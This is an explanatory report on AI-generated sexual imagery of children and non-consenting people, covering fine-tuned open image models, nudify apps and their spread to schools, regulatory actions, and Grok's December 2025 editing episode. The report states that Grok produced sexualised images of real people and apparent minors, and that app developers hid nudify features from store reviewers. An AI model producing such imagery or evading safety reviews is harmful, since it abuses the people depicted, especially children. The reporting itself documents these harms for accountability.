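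Cui and colleagues ran the files through a commercial detection tool to find out which models people had used. The tool attributed about 42% of the fully generated images to the Stable Diffusion family and another 15% to a second open model. One open video model accounted for two thirds of the videos. These figures exclude photographs in which only the clothing had changed, because the tool often classified them as real.

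The researchers sorted the people in the images by whether they were famous, not by age, so the 24,105 items can't be added to any total for CSAM. Some of the people may well have been under eighteen, but there is no way to estimate how many from the published figures. The study is relevant to children mainly because it documents a method that required only one ordinary photograph and allowed a person with no technical skill to get a stranger to do the rest.

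The automated sorting also made errors. The tool that separated celebrities from other people was right for 88% of 100 test images. The researchers checked 200 videos, found that more than 98% were AI-generated sexual content, and treated every video as such. These errors could shift the percentages by a few points, but they are too small to overturn the finding that people mostly asked for pictures of private individuals.

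### Filters, licences and removals

In 2023 the IWF asked AI companies to state plainly in their terms that users may not generate CSAM. By July 2024, according to the IWF, Stability AI, OpenAI and many others had done so. Stability AI had also become the first AI company to join the IWF, and LAION had begun working with the charity. Some developers of open models had added safety features, including filters for unsafe content, to new releases.

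Developers can argue that the offender is the person who makes the image, because their licences forbid making such images and they have filtered later versions. Even the IWF's first study lends this argument some support, describing text-to-image software as "a neutral tool". An offender who removes a filter, gathers abuse images and trains a model on them has also taken several deliberate steps that the developer prohibited.

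Earlier versions of the models are still in circulation. Thiel reported in 2023 that an older version of Stable Diffusion remained the most popular model for explicit imagery because users disliked its more heavily filtered successors. On the forum that the IWF studied in spring 2024, users linked to models that had apparently been trained on CSAM, of which 35% were for a newer release and the rest were for older ones. On 4chan in early 2026, the most common base for shared fine-tunes was still a Stable Diffusion release from 2023.

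Filtering has not always worked in newer models either. The developers of the video model that dominated on 4chan say they removed inappropriate content from its training data, but Cui and colleagues found that users could adapt it to sexual content fairly easily. Forum members whom the IWF observed in 2024 dismissed safety training in new models and expected they could override it.

Filtering new releases may still be useful. The IWF saw offenders moving to newer models because the pictures were more realistic, which suggests that older models do not satisfy them for long. If developers can make a safeguard that survives retraining, they can deny offenders that added realism. The developers' argument is much weaker for the original 2022 release, because any user could remove its main technical barrier.

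Websites that host models can take a file down. Thiel called on platforms to stop offering the older version of Stable Diffusion and singled out Civitai, according to Fortune. According to the 4chan study, users of the board shared 1,451 fine-tunes that their makers had labelled as sexually explicit. Nearly all had first appeared on Civitai or Hugging Face, another large host. The original site had deleted 63% of them at least once, but copies were still available elsewhere.

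That figure probably understates how effective removal is. The researchers counted only models that people could still download, so they would have missed any that a host had successfully removed. Almost all the explicit models in the sample that reproduced a specific person were of female celebrities, and hosts may act faster on models of children. Cui and colleagues still make a reasonable case that hosts should check files before publication, since one download before removal is enough to keep a model in circulation.

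### Prosecuting the makers

Police and prosecutors have pursued the people who make the images. Hugh Nelson, 27, pleaded guilty to 16 charges, and in October 2024 a judge at Bolton Crown Court sentenced him to 18 years in prison and a further six on extended licence. Nelson had taken commissions in encrypted chatrooms, turned photographs of real children into abuse images, and earned around £5,000 in 18 months, according to the Crown Prosecution Service's *Man who used AI technology to create child sexual abuse images jailed*.

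Nelson's 18-year sentence is a poor guide to what English courts will impose for AI-generated images alone, because three of the charges were for encouraging other people to rape a child under thirteen. His case is also not a clear example of someone misusing an open model. He used a US company's commercial software with an AI function, according to ABC News' *British man sentenced to 18 years for using AI*. English law did not require prosecutors to show what kind of tool he had used, since the images were criminal either way.

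In February 2025 Europol, the EU's police agency, supported authorities from 19 countries in Operation Cumberland, which targeted a group that distributed fully AI-generated child sexual abuse material. The operation identified 273 suspects and led to 25 arrests. According to the IWF, Europol said the lack of national laws on such material made the case "exceptionally challenging for investigators".

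In the United States, the case that has tested the law furthest involves Stable Diffusion. Federal prosecutors allege that Steven Anderegg, a Wisconsin man arrested in 2024, used it to make thousands of realistic images of young children and sent some to a child under sixteen. His devices held more than 13,000 AI-generated images, many of them CSAM, according to a court filing described by The Independent. Prosecutors charged him with producing, distributing and possessing such material, and with transferring it to a minor.

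Anderegg argued that he had a right to make and keep obscene material in his home. He relied on *Stanley v. Georgia*, in which the Supreme Court ruled in 1969 that a state could not punish someone merely for possessing obscene material at home. District judge James Peterson accepted this argument for possession and dismissed that charge, but did not accept it for production. The government appealed.

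On 25 August 2026 the Seventh Circuit, the federal appeals court for Illinois, Indiana and Wisconsin, upheld the dismissal. It held that *Stanley* and *Ashcroft v. Free Speech Coalition*, the 2002 ruling on synthetic images, had already rejected every justification the government offered, according to LAW.co's *United States v. Steven Anderegg* (2026). The three judges were unanimous, and their decision covers only images that do not depict a particular child, according to PACT's *Federal Appeals Court Holds that Home Possession of AI-Generated CSAM is Constitutionally Protected* (2026). The appeal concerned only the possession charge, according to Reason's *Home Possession of AI-Generated Porn Depicting Fake Children Remains Constitutionally Protected* (2026), so the decision did not resolve the other charges.

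In those three states, therefore, prosecutors can't use the 2003 obscenity statute to punish someone just for keeping pictures of invented children at home. A downloaded model makes such pictures easy to create and hard for anyone else to notice. The ruling doesn't protect anyone who shares the pictures, and training a model on real abuse images requires possessing them, which is itself a crime. According to Mealey's *7th Circuit* (2026), one judge agreed that precedent dictated the result but wrote separately that courts would benefit from new Supreme Court guidance, given how far the technology had advanced since the Court's last ruling.

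## How did nudify apps reach schoolchildren, and who has acted against them?

Retraining an open model takes some technical skill, but a pupil using a nudify app needs only a phone and a photograph of a classmate, often one the classmate posted herself. Journalists have counted publicly reported incidents at 90 schools since 2023, involving more than 600 pupils. The true number is probably higher, since schools tend to handle pupils' misconduct privately.

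### Four schools

In September 2023, families in Almendralejo, a town in south-western Spain, discovered that boys had taken pictures of local girls from social media, used an app to make the girls look naked, and shared the images on WhatsApp and Telegram. More than 20 girls aged 11 to 17 came forward. In 2024 a juvenile court in Badajoz convicted 15 pupils of creating child abuse images and of offences against the girls' moral integrity. It gave them a year's probation and ordered them to attend classes on equality and the responsible use of technology. Spain does not prosecute children under 14, so the court dealt only with pupils aged 14 or over.

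A month after the Almendralejo case broke, girls at Westfield High School in New Jersey learned that boys had made fake nudes of them. The school did not confirm how many girls were affected, but news reports put the number at more than 30. One of them, Francesca Mani, who was 14 at the time, has since campaigned for new laws. Her mother said the school suspended one boy for only a day or two. Another girl sued a classmate. According to her complaint, the police brought no charges because they could not use the information the school had gathered and because the pupils involved would not cooperate or hand over their devices.

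In February 2024, fake nudes of 16 eighth-graders, typically aged 13 or 14, circulated at a California middle school, according to the San Francisco City Attorney's *City Attorney shuts down 10 websites that create nonconsensual deepfake pornography* (2025). The school, in Beverly Hills, responded much more strictly than Westfield did, and the district expelled five pupils.

In August 2025, girls at a middle school in Lafourche Parish, Louisiana, told a counsellor and a sheriff's deputy that boys were sharing fake nudes of them. The boys were using Snapchat, where messages disappear after viewing, so the adults could not find the images and the principal doubted that they existed. On the bus home, a 13-year-old girl saw a classmate showing one of the pictures to a friend and attacked a boy. The school sent her to an alternative school for more than ten weeks. Investigators eventually found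 fake nudes of eight girls and two adults, and the sheriff's office charged two boys under a new state law on spreading AI-generated images.

Punishments for the pupils who made or shared these images ranged from a day's suspension to a criminal conviction. Some of the difference comes from the law, since Spanish prosecutors could already charge the older pupils with creating child abuse images, while Louisiana's statute was new. But in Westfield and Lafourche Parish, the adults also had trouble getting evidence. Schools can't search a pupil's phone as the police can, and the messages may be gone by the time the police arrive.

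### Who runs the tools, and how they make money

Most nudify services have a simple interface and charge for the result. The San Francisco City Attorney's office says operators have trained free open-source models further on pornography and CSAM. The operators therefore depend on the same releases as the forum users described above, but they have done the technical work for their customers.

The office filed a lawsuit in 2024 over 16 of the most-visited sites. It said people had visited them hundreds of millions of times in a year. Some sites accepted only pictures of adults, while others also let users make nude images of children. The owner of one site advertised it as a way to get a woman's nudes without wasting time on dates.

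Nudify sites seem to outnumber their owners. *Mapping the Nudify Tools Ecosystem* (2026), by ISD, a think tank that studies online harm, describes clusters of connected operators that share hosting and branding and choose jurisdictions that help them evade enforcement. A regulator that closes one domain may therefore leave its owner with several others running on the same equipment.

Operators also pay other people to find customers. AI Forensics, a European non-profit that investigates technology platforms, studied Telegram chat groups where people in Italy and Spain traded non-consensual intimate imagery. According to The Decoder's *Nudifying bots, deepfakes, and automated archives*, some members promoted nudify bots, automated accounts that turn a photograph sent in a chat into a fake nude, and claimed to earn a 40% commission. The researchers counted 24,671 active users across the groups,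 though many may have come for other kinds of imagery.

### Reaching pupils through messages and the open web

Chad Steel, a digital forensics researcher at George Mason University, led a survey in which many teenagers already knew how to reach nudify services through messaging apps or directly on the web, according to Claims Journal's *Instagram, Facebook Ran AI ‘Nudify’ Ads from China, NGO Says* (2026). He warned that action by social networks and app stores might therefore have limited effect.

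Telegram is hard to police because group owners can rebuild quickly. AI Forensics found that groups reopened under the same name within hours of being closed. Users can also pay inside the app with Telegram Stars, a virtual currency sold through Apple's and Google's app stores. ISD notes that this lets them avoid the checks that ordinary payment companies make. Apple and Google can thus end up handling payments for nudify services that their stores do not carry.

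Operators of nudify sites, or their associates, have used fake accounts to promote the sites on X. In *Don't Look at This Photograph*, Graphika, a company that analyses social networks, identified a network of about 45,000 accounts that had promoted one nudify service since April 2025, and judged them very likely to be automated or inauthentic. The number of teenagers who saw the posts is unknown.

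### Meta's advertisements and its lawsuit

Paid advertising is much better documented, because Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, keeps a public library of the ads it runs. In January 2025, 404 Media reported that the makers of a group of nudify apps called CrushAI had bought thousands of ads on the two networks through fake profiles. That June, Meta sued Joy Timeline HK Limited, the Hong Kong company it held responsible. The Next Web's *Facebook and Instagram ran nudify-app ads from a single Chinese firm* (2026) reports more than 87,000 ads in that case, on at least 135 pages.

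Meta sued the company in Hong Kong to stop it from advertising the apps on Meta's platforms. A victory would not punish anyone for making abuse imagery or require the owner to shut down the apps. No judgment appears to have been reported.

Meta may also have sued only part of the business. Within a week, *Meta's Suit Against Hong Kong Firm Was Just the Beginning* (2025), by the investigative group Bellingcat, identified two more companies that appeared linked to the CrushAI apps, one in Hong Kong and one in Wuhan, China.

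Meta announced at the same time that it was building new technology to detect such ads, but researchers kept finding them. ISD found over 600 identical ads shown to British users between April and July 2025. Indicator, a publication that investigates digital deception, counted at least 9,156 ads for 11 tools from 10 September 2025 to the end of autumn, which brought its total for the year to more than 25,000 (*Nonconsensual nude generators had another banner year*).

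The following year was little better. Indicator's *Meta ran at least 11,000 ads for AI nudifiers this year* covers 11,336 ads that appeared from February 2026 onwards. Meta eventually removed 85.7% of them and took no action against the other 1,616. The ads reached millions of users, and removing an ad doesn't undo the views it has already had. Blocking ads before publication would matter more, but these counts can't measure how well Meta does that because they exclude ads it rejected at review.

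In July 2026 the Tech Transparency Project, a research group in Washington, traced a network of nudify ads to GatherOne, a partner Meta had authorised to sell its advertising in China. Meta's systems removed many of the ads or disabled the accounts behind them, but other accounts in the network kept advertising. A handful of the apps had 2.5 million downloads in total, though nobody knows how many came from the ads.

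In September the same group reported that Meta had run more than 300 ads in 2026 containing suspected AI-generated CSAM, many of them for nudify apps, according to The Straits Times' *Meta ran over 300 ads with suspected AI child abuse, NGO says* (2026). One ad animated a photograph that a girl had posted on Instagram of herself in a sports uniform to show her performing a sex act. The ads reached more than 29,000 people. Meta had removed about half by 1 September and took down the rest after the group shared its findings. A company spokesman said that Meta does not tolerate nudify apps or child exploitation, real or AI-generated, and that the people behind such ads often change tactics to evade its systems.

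These counts show that a pupil could come across a nudify tool without looking for one, and that an ad could use a girl's own photograph, but they don't measure how many people under eighteen saw the ads.

### What a 13-year-old can download

Apple and Google both prohibit nudify apps in their app stores. In January 2026 the Tech Transparency Project found more than 100 across the two stores, and each company removed more than two dozen after the group and CNBC contacted it. The group then found more by testing the stores' search functions, as it reported in *Dangerous by Design*. Apple removed another 15 and Google another seven.

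For its third investigation that year, the group set up four accounts for a fictional 13-year-old boy in the United States, two with Apple and two with Google. One account in each pair had default settings and the other had parental controls. Researchers entered 14 search terms, from explicit ones to general photo-editing phrases, and tested the first 15 apps returned for each term. Both stores blocked four of the explicit terms, and Apple blocked a fifth.

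The accounts could still reach 135 nudify apps in all, according to the Tech Transparency Project's *How Apple and Google Make It Easy for Kids to Access Nudify Apps* (2026). Each account could download dozens, with or without parental controls, and both stores showed the boy ads for them. The controls failed mainly because both companies base an app's age rating on what its developer tells them. On the restricted accounts, a parent would still have had to approve each download, but the rating would have made the app look suitable. Apps already on the test phones kept working after Apple or Google removed them from the store.

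The group attributes 5.5 billion downloads and $3.9 billion in revenue to the 135 apps. These totals cover all uses of the apps, and much of that use may have been innocent, since the search terms included general ones for photo editing and face swapping. The researchers established that a child could get the tools, but they tested them only with AI-generated pictures of women, so they did not determine how many would refuse a picture of a child.

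Researchers at Cornell and Georgetown had reached a similar result for face-swap apps. Of the 155 apps in the audit mentioned earlier, 109 produced fake nudes. Another 16 refused some attempts and allowed others, according to Indicator's *Most faceswap apps in the Apple and Google stores could be used*, and the remaining 30 refused consistently.

App stores have difficulty identifying nudify apps because, as Mai and colleagues explain, these apps rely on operations that are harmless on their own and common in ordinary photo editors, such as replacing a selected part of a picture. Banning every app that uses those operations would remove many ordinary photo editors, while relying on app descriptions would miss developers who lie. A better test is to ask the app for a nude image and see what it does, as the researchers did. Apple and Google could do this before approving an app, although they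 would miss any app that changes afterwards.

Three days after the Tech Transparency Project contacted Apple about the October report, the company banned non-consensual intimate imagery in its developer guidelines and tightened its rule against hidden features. Apple said it removes developers who add nudify functions after app review, a tactic it called "bait-and-switch". Google said it had suspended the violating apps and restricted related searches.

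### The apps that hid from reviewers

Two weeks later, Wired published research by AI Forensics on a network that had used this tactic. The network had more than 400 apps and websites, according to IBTimes Australia's *Hundreds of Innocent-Looking AI Apps Secretly Hid Sexual Deepfake Tools*. The apps looked like pet-photo editors, language tutors or workout coaches. Under certain conditions, they loaded a hidden page where users could upload a photograph and choose from dozens of explicit templates, some showing sexual violence.

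The app showed different versions depending on the user's location, language and device. Installing it after tapping a Facebook or Instagram ad for the sexual feature appeared to be one trigger for the hidden page. A reviewer who opened the same app from the store would probably have seen only the pet editor. Users bought credits through Apple's and Google's payment systems, so both companies handled money for a service their rules forbade.

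AI Forensics could link so many apps because Paul Bouchaud, who led the research, took their code apart and found a list of related apps and web domains. Far fewer were available at any one time. Researchers found 27 on Google Play in September, with more than 350,000 downloads in total, and Apple removed 19 after Wired contacted it. Google had already removed most of the apps by then. Apple said the apps had changed after passing its review.

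Meta took action against 11,600 advertising accounts and 15,000 pages linked to the network. According to ETV Bharat's *Over 400 Hidden DeepFake Apps Bypass Apple And Google Safety Checks* (2026), Meta had already banned a company reportedly behind the network from advertising in 2025, after the company failed to comply with a letter telling it to stop. Some of the apps had been available for about a year when Wired published. If the reports about the company are right, the ban did little to stop the people behind it from returning with new names and accounts.

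### Two kinds of penalty

Public authorities have acted against the operators themselves, but mostly for letting children see sexual content rather than for the making of sexual images of children. An operator can fix the first problem by checking users' ages, but an adult who passes the check may still be able to upload a picture of a child. The main cases divide as follows, with Meta's private suit included for comparison.

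| Case | Alleged or established wrong | Penalty or order | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| San Francisco against Briver, 2025 | Making fake nudes of adults and children | $100,000 and a permanent ban on running such sites | Its sites closed |
| Ofcom against Itai Tech, 2025 | No age checks; ignored a request for information | £50,000 and £5,000 | It blocked UK users and paid |
| eSafety against a UK-based provider, 2025 | Failing to prevent the creation of child abuse material | Formal warning | It left Australia; the services returned under new owners with age checks |
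| eSafety against another provider, 2026 | No age checks | Order to comply within 14 days | Three services closed to Australians |
| Meta against Joy Timeline, 2025 | Advertising nudify apps against Meta's rules | No judgment reported | Nudify ads from other sources continued |

### San Francisco's lawsuit

David Chiu, the San Francisco City Attorney, brought the broadest case. Two of his senior litigators, both mothers of teenage daughters, had the idea after reading an article about girls victimised with AI-generated pornography. Chiu told Mantzarlis (2026), in *San Francisco's city attorney sued the operators of 22 AI nudifiers*, that he was surprised nobody had gone after the websites before.

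Victims had found it hard to sue for themselves because, according to Chiu, it is almost impossible to work out which website made a given image. His office instead sued over the business as a whole, using California's Unfair Competition Law, which lets public lawyers act against unlawful business practices. The office argued that the operators broke state and federal laws on deepfake pornography, image-based abuse and child pornography. This let it ask a court to close the sites without proving which of them had produced the fake nudes at a particular school.

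The first result came in May 2025, when the San Francisco Superior Court approved a settlement with Briver LLC. Briver had run two websites, since closed, that let users make fake nudes of adults and children. The company agreed to pay $100,000, and its owners accepted a permanent ban on running such sites. This is the closest any penalty so far has come to punishing the making of abuse imagery. But because Briver settled, no judge had to decide at trial whether running a nudify site breaks the child pornography laws.

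By February 2026 a second defendant had settled, and Chiu's office expected default judgments against three companies. It was still trying to deliver the court papers to another defendant. A court issues a default judgment when a defendant does not respond to the lawsuit, but an operator abroad who ignored the lawsuit may also ignore the resulting order.

The office has had more success with the websites than with their owners. Ten were offline or unreachable in California by June 2025, and 11 by February 2026. Some companies that register web addresses helped take them down. Chiu said only that the 11 were shut down "at least in California", so people elsewhere may still be able to use some of them.

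The closures did not shrink the market much either. In October 2025, ten leading nudify sites that Indicator tracked together had more than 10 million visits, 4% more than six months earlier. One of the best-known had 1.98 million, over twice its monthly average from December 2024 to May 2025. Customers who lost one site seem to have found another easily, though traffic might have grown faster without the lawsuit.

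### Ofcom's fine for missing age checks

In the California lawsuit, Itai Tech is one of the three defendants against which Chiu expected default judgments. In May 2025 Britain's Ofcom also began investigating the company over a nudify site with no apparent age checks. Section 81 of the Online Safety Act requires providers that publish pornography to use highly effective checks to keep children from seeing it.

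Itai Tech did not answer a formal request for information that Ofcom sent in June until after Ofcom announced in September that it provisionally considered the company in breach. On 20 November, Ofcom fined the company £50,000 for the missing age checks and £5,000 for the late answer, according to Ofcom's *Investigation whether Itai Tech Ltd has failed to comply* (2025).

The company, a foreign-facing operator that had at first ignored Ofcom, paid and blocked visitors with British internet addresses. Ofcom closed the case in January 2026 and said it would keep monitoring the block. This was a success by the ordinary measures of enforcement, but a pupil can still get past such a block with a virtual private network, which makes a connection appear to come from another country.

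Ofcom fined Itai Tech because children could have seen pornography on its site, not because of the images the site produced. The company could have complied by checking users' ages and continuing to serve adults. Such checks may help a girl if a classmate tries to upload her photograph, but not if an adult does, so they are more useful in school cases than they first appear.

In September 2026 Ofcom turned to the sharing of intimate images, opening a programme on whether adult sites and messaging services use hash matching to find non-consensual intimate imagery. By late October it was investigating two adult services that it chose not to name. Ofcom's *Enforcement programme into measures being taken by services* (2026) describes contacts with 25 high-risk services, several of which were adopting a shared hash-matching system. Hash matching could slow the spread of fakes that someone has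 already reported, but it does not stop nudify services from making new ones.

### Australia's warnings

Australia has done the most to link nudify services to schools. In September 2025, its online safety regulator, the eSafety Commissioner, formally warned a UK-based company whose services people had used to make sexual exploitation material of Australian schoolchildren. eSafety did not name the company, to avoid promoting it. The warning was based on an industry standard under Australia's Online Safety Act, which is separate from the British law of the same name. eSafety alleged that the company had enabled users to create child abuse material, not that it lacked age checks.

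The company withdrew from Australia that November. In eSafety's announcement at the time, Commissioner Julie Inman Grant said she believed this would have a tangible impact on the number of children falling victim in Australian schools. But the services later returned under new ownership, this time with age checks, according to eSafety's *Another three ‘nudifying’ services go dark in Australia as regulatory pressure mounts*.

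That return makes the case harder to judge, because eSafety does not say whether the new owners also added safeguards against sexual images of children. The regulator had acted because the services could produce such images, and it now counts them among those that have taken measures to comply. If the owners added only age checks, the services are harder for pupils to use, but adults can still make sexual images of children with them.

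Later cases were about age checks from the start. Australian codes require AI services to keep under-18s away from sexually explicit material. In May 2026 eSafety gave one provider 14 days to comply. Its service had 50,000 visits a month from Australia. The provider instead blocked Australians from that service and two related ones. The landing pages remained visible, but their content was blurred and users could not log in. The services said they would stay offline in Australia until they had age checks, which implies they may come back too.

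Another provider received an order in early June and promised to comply. By eSafety's count, the seven most widely used nudify services in Australia had by then either withdrawn or taken steps to meet their obligations. People had previously visited them hundreds of thousands of times a month. This is a broader effect than Ofcom or Chiu can point to. eSafety achieved it without announcing a fine in any of these cases, but a provider that ignored an order risked a civil penalty of up to A$49.5 million, and eSafety could have told search engines to remove its site from their results.

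The effect of the withdrawals on schools is less clear. eSafety has described the likely effect on pupils but has not published a count of incidents before and after the withdrawals. Pupils could have moved to smaller sites, messaging bots or the apps in Apple's and Google's stores.

### Pressure on Apple, Google and other suppliers

Regulators have begun to look at the companies that nudify operators rely on. In July 2026 Chiu sent Apple and Google letters demanding that they remove 13 apps and stop working with the developers. Engadget's *Apple and Google ordered by San Francisco attorney to take action* reports that Chiu accused the two companies of "aiding and abetting" the spread of non-consensual intimate images. 9to5Mac's *Apple ordered to remove 8 AI nonconsensual undressing apps* reports that eight of the apps were on Apple's store and five on Google's, and that most of the developers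 presented them as face-swapping tools. Although both headlines use the word "ordered", the letters were a city lawyer's demands, which only a court could make binding.

In Australia, eSafety is examining whether app stores and search engines meet their own duties when they lead users to nudify services. An advantage of this approach is that Apple and Google, unlike many nudify operators, have local offices and a lot to lose. They can also act against hundreds of apps at once. None of the cases above relied on a law specifically against nudify tools, and the European Union's ban only began to apply in December 2026.

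## What did Grok do with photographs of real children?

In late December 2025, anyone with an X account could reply to a photograph and have Grok post an altered version underneath. Most people who misused this feature asked Grok to show women in bikinis or underwear, but some asked for the same edits to photographs of girls, and Grok produced those images too. X announced a block on such edits on 14 January 2026, but Grok's own app and website kept making sexualised pictures of real people. The most widely quoted estimate is that in 11 days Grok posted about 23,000 sexualised images that appear to show children, but nobody knows how many of them were CSAM.

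### How the requests began

xAI had allowed sexual material for some time. In August 2025 it added a "spicy mode" to its image and video tool so that verified adult subscribers could make sensual content, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Elon Musk company bot apologizes for sharing sexualized images of children* (2026). People were already asking Grok to undress women in photographs on X. Others complained about it, and one post in June 2025 got more than 27 million views, according to the Washington Post reporters Siddiqui, Tiku and Dwoskin, in *Elon Musk’s xAI mission tried to boost users*.

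In December xAI opened image editing to every account on X. Newswav dates the feature to 29 December, but a post on Grok's account described an image of two girls dated 28 December, so some users could evidently edit photographs earlier. To edit a photograph, a user tagged Grok in a reply and wrote what to change. The result appeared publicly, where the person in the photograph and their followers could see it.

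Copyleaks, a company that detects AI-generated content, thinks the trend may have started with adult-content creators who had Grok sexualise their own pictures as advertising. Gold (2026) reported for CNN in *Elon Musk’s xAI under fire for failing to rein in ‘digital undressing’* that other users almost immediately did the same to women who had not agreed to it. Musk reposted pictures of himself and Bill Gates in bikinis.

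*Grok Unleashed* (Bouchaud, 2026), written for AI Forensics, analysed 50,000 posts that mentioned Grok between 25 December and 1 January. About 95% were replies, nearly all by people who had not written the original post. At least a quarter of the 50,000 posts asked for an image.

Most of the examples involving minors showed teenagers, the large majority of them girls, who had posted pictures of themselves with a harmless request. Other users then replied asking for sexual changes, and Grok made them. The worst examples Bouchaud lists all come from replies to one post, so they prove that Grok would make such images but can't be used to estimate how often it did. Other images showed children who looked younger than five.

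xAI's ban on sexualising children had been in force since 2 January 2025, so putting a girl in a bikini broke the rules. The same edit of an adult was a less obvious breach. The policy prohibited pornographic depictions of real people, and a picture of someone in a bikini is not necessarily pornographic, although xAI also banned violations of a person's privacy.

### Two weeks of partial fixes

On 1 January a user complained on X that the feature worked on pictures of children. An xAI employee thanked the user and said the team was looking into it.

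The next day, Grok's account posted, "We've identified lapses in safeguards and are urgently fixing them" (quoted in Fatimah, 2026, *Grok under fire for sexualizing women and children's images*). Another post acknowledged "isolated cases" of images showing minors in minimal clothing, and a third contained an apology for the 28 December image of two girls, estimated to be 12 to 16 years old, in sexualised clothing.

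Grok wrote the apology at a user's request, and xAI itself had still said nothing, according to Ars Technica's *xAI silent after Grok sexualized images of kids* (2026). Several news outlets nonetheless treated these posts as a confession. A chatbot will write an apology or a denial if asked, so the posts are poor evidence of what the company knew or planned. The images themselves are better documented. Bloomberg Law's *Grok Makes Sexual Images of Kids as Users Test AI Guardrails* (2026) reports that Grok had published pictures of minors in minimal clothing, which were later taken down.

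In its first official response, on 3 January, X promised to remove illegal content, permanently suspend the accounts responsible and work with law enforcement. Musk warned that anyone who used Grok to make illegal content would face the same consequences as someone who uploaded it. Ars Technica's *X blames users for Grok-generated CSAM; no fixes announced* (2026) reports that neither X nor Musk announced a change to Grok.

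On 9 January, X limited image generation and editing through Grok's account to paying subscribers. AI Forensics' *AI-generated Image Abuse* (2026) reports that verified users made 22% of the images before the change and virtually all of them afterwards. The limit must have shut out many casual users, and some subscribers may have been more careful because the company had their payment details. But subscribers could still ask for the same edits, even though the policy banned sexualising children. Futurism (2026) notes that Grok's website was also still making graphic sexual images for free, including some of apparent children.

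The most substantial fix came on 14 January, when X announced that it had taken technical measures to stop Grok's account from editing pictures of real people to show them in revealing clothing. The measures applied to all users, including subscribers, according to Bloomberg Law's *XAI Blocks Grok From Making Sexualized Images of Real People* (2026). X also said it would stop people from generating such images in places where they are illegal, and that xAI would do the same in the Grok app. The app's protection depended on local law, and X did not name the jurisdictions.

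With this block, xAI restricted edits of adults that its written policy did not clearly forbid. By 12 July 2026, the policy included a clause against nudifying real people, according to ConductAtlas' *Prohibition on Nudifying Real Persons* (2026). A monitoring service first captured the clause on that date, but xAI may have added it earlier. The ban on sexualising children stayed almost word for word the same in xAI's *Terms of Service* of April 2026 and its acceptable use policy of that August.

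### What testers found after each fix

In the last week of December, about half of the images that AI Forensics sampled from Grok's account on X showed people in minimal attire. By 13 and 14 January, the share had fallen below 10%. The drop came before X's announcement or on the same day, so the company may have changed Grok earlier than it said, or limiting access to subscribers may have changed what people asked for.

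On the day of the announcement, however, a reporter for The Verge still found it easy to turn photographs of real people into sexualised ones with Grok's app and website (Peters, 2026, *X claims it has stopped Grok from undressing people*). Siddiqui and colleagues found that American users could still make revealing pictures of real people in the app.

AI Forensics then analysed 2,000 user conversations with Grok. Most of the content showed nudity or sexual activity, and some of the people depicted appeared to be minors. The group was still finding such material on 19 January and alerted French regulators and Point de Contact, a French organisation that identifies and reports CSAM. AI Forensics did not publish a count.

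The most systematic test came from Reuters' *Exclusive-Despite new curbs, Elon Musk’s Grok at times produces sexualized images* (2026), published on 3 February. Nine reporters uploaded fully clothed photographs of themselves and one another and asked for sexually provocative or humiliating versions. The Independent's *Grok generates sexualised images even when told subjects don’t consent* gives the results:

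| Dates | Requests | Sexualised images produced | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14–16 January | 55 | 45 | 82% |
| 27–28 January | 43 | 29 | 67% |

The drop between the two rounds could well be chance, given how few requests there were, and Reuters could not tell whether xAI had changed anything. In 31 of the 45 successful requests in the first round, the reporters had told Grok that the person was particularly vulnerable, and in 17 they had said the purpose was to degrade the person.

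Grok rejected a request as inappropriate only seven times. The other failed requests ended in an error, no response, or a picture of somebody else. When the reporters tried the same or nearly the same requests with ChatGPT, Gemini and Meta's Llama, all three refused every time. xAI answered questions about the findings with "Legacy Media Lies".

The Verge reported that, in another test, Grok still readily undressed men. A reporter used pictures of himself and paid nothing, according to Engadget's *Grok, which maybe stopped undressing women without their consent, still undresses men*. The website did not require an account.

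In June 2026, Wired found that Grok's site was still hosting sexualised deepfakes of famous women, according to IBTimes UK's *Grok Continues Hosting Sexualised Deepfakes of Famous Women Months After xAI Pledge*. The images could have been months old, so the finding is better evidence of poor removal than of a failure to block new images.

The Reuters and Verge tests used photographs of adults, and a tester could not lawfully try to make abuse imagery of a real child. Grok may have had a separate age filter that worked better than its handling of consent. But the tests suggest that the app gave little protection to photographs of teenagers who could pass for adults. The most direct evidence about minors after the block is the material AI Forensics reported in January. New Mexico also alleges in a December 2026 complaint that Grok made CSAM of real children in the state, according to Infobae's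 *Demandan a Elon Musk y xAI por crear imágenes explícitas de niños* (2026). No court has yet tested the claim.

### How many images showed children?

AI Forensics, the Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH) and The New York Times (2026) measured what Grok's account posted on X around New Year, but only AI Forensics and CCDH looked for children in those posts.

| | Period | Images examined | Sexualised images overall | Images appearing to show minors |
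|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Forensics | 25 December–1 January | 20,000 | 53% showed people in minimal attire | 2% of all images, whatever the clothing; 30 images in minimal attire |
| CCDH | 29 December–8 January | 20,000 | 65% sexualised | 101 sexualised images |
| The New York Times | 1–7 January | 525,000 | At least 1.8 million of women over nine days | None given |

AI Forensics' 2% figure is the share of the 20,000 images, not the 50,000 posts, that showed someone who looked 18 or younger, regardless of clothing. Google's Gemini model estimated the ages. Bouchaud then reviewed this group by hand and found 30 images, or 0.15% of the sample, of young women or girls in minimal attire, mostly bikinis or transparent clothes. Because the review covered only images that Gemini had marked as showing someone young, it would have missed any minor Gemini misclassified as an adult.

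CCDH randomly sampled 20,000 of the roughly 4.6 million images that Grok posted publicly during the 11 days studied. It classified 12,995 as sexualised, of which 101 probably showed children, according to The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot Grok flooded X with millions of sexualized images*. CCDH used AI to help classify the images, and a CCDH spokesperson described the sample as "manually reviewed" in South West Londoner's *Concerns rise over online harm after data reveals scale of sexualised images*.

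The sample contained 101 images of children out of 20,000, or 0.505%. Applying that rate to 4.6 million images gives 23,230. CCDH published 23,338, which implies that it used an unrounded total of about 4.62 million. Another random sample of the same size would probably contain a slightly different number of images of children, and the usual 95% margin for a count this small is about twice its square root, or 20 images either way. Each image in the sample represents about 231 images on X, so the estimate ranges from roughly 19,000 to 28,000.

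This range assumes that CCDH judged every age correctly, which is hard to do with older teenagers. Errors about age could easily affect the estimate more than chance error in the sample. If 1% of the roughly 12,900 sexualised images that CCDH did not class as showing children showed someone under 18, the estimated total would more than double, to about 53,000. If a fifth of the 101 images it did class as showing children showed adults, the total would fall to about 18,700.

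The AI Forensics count points to a lower figure than CCDH's 23,338. If 0.15% of the 4.6 million images showed minors in minimal attire, there would be about 7,000 of them. The gap is too large to be due to chance, but the studies did not measure quite the same thing. AI Forensics stopped on 1 January and counted only minimal attire, while CCDH covered another week and also counted sexual positions and bodily fluids. AI Forensics also does not claim that its collection was representative. CCDH's method is better suited to estimating a total, though its figure for children is less certain than such an exact number suggests.

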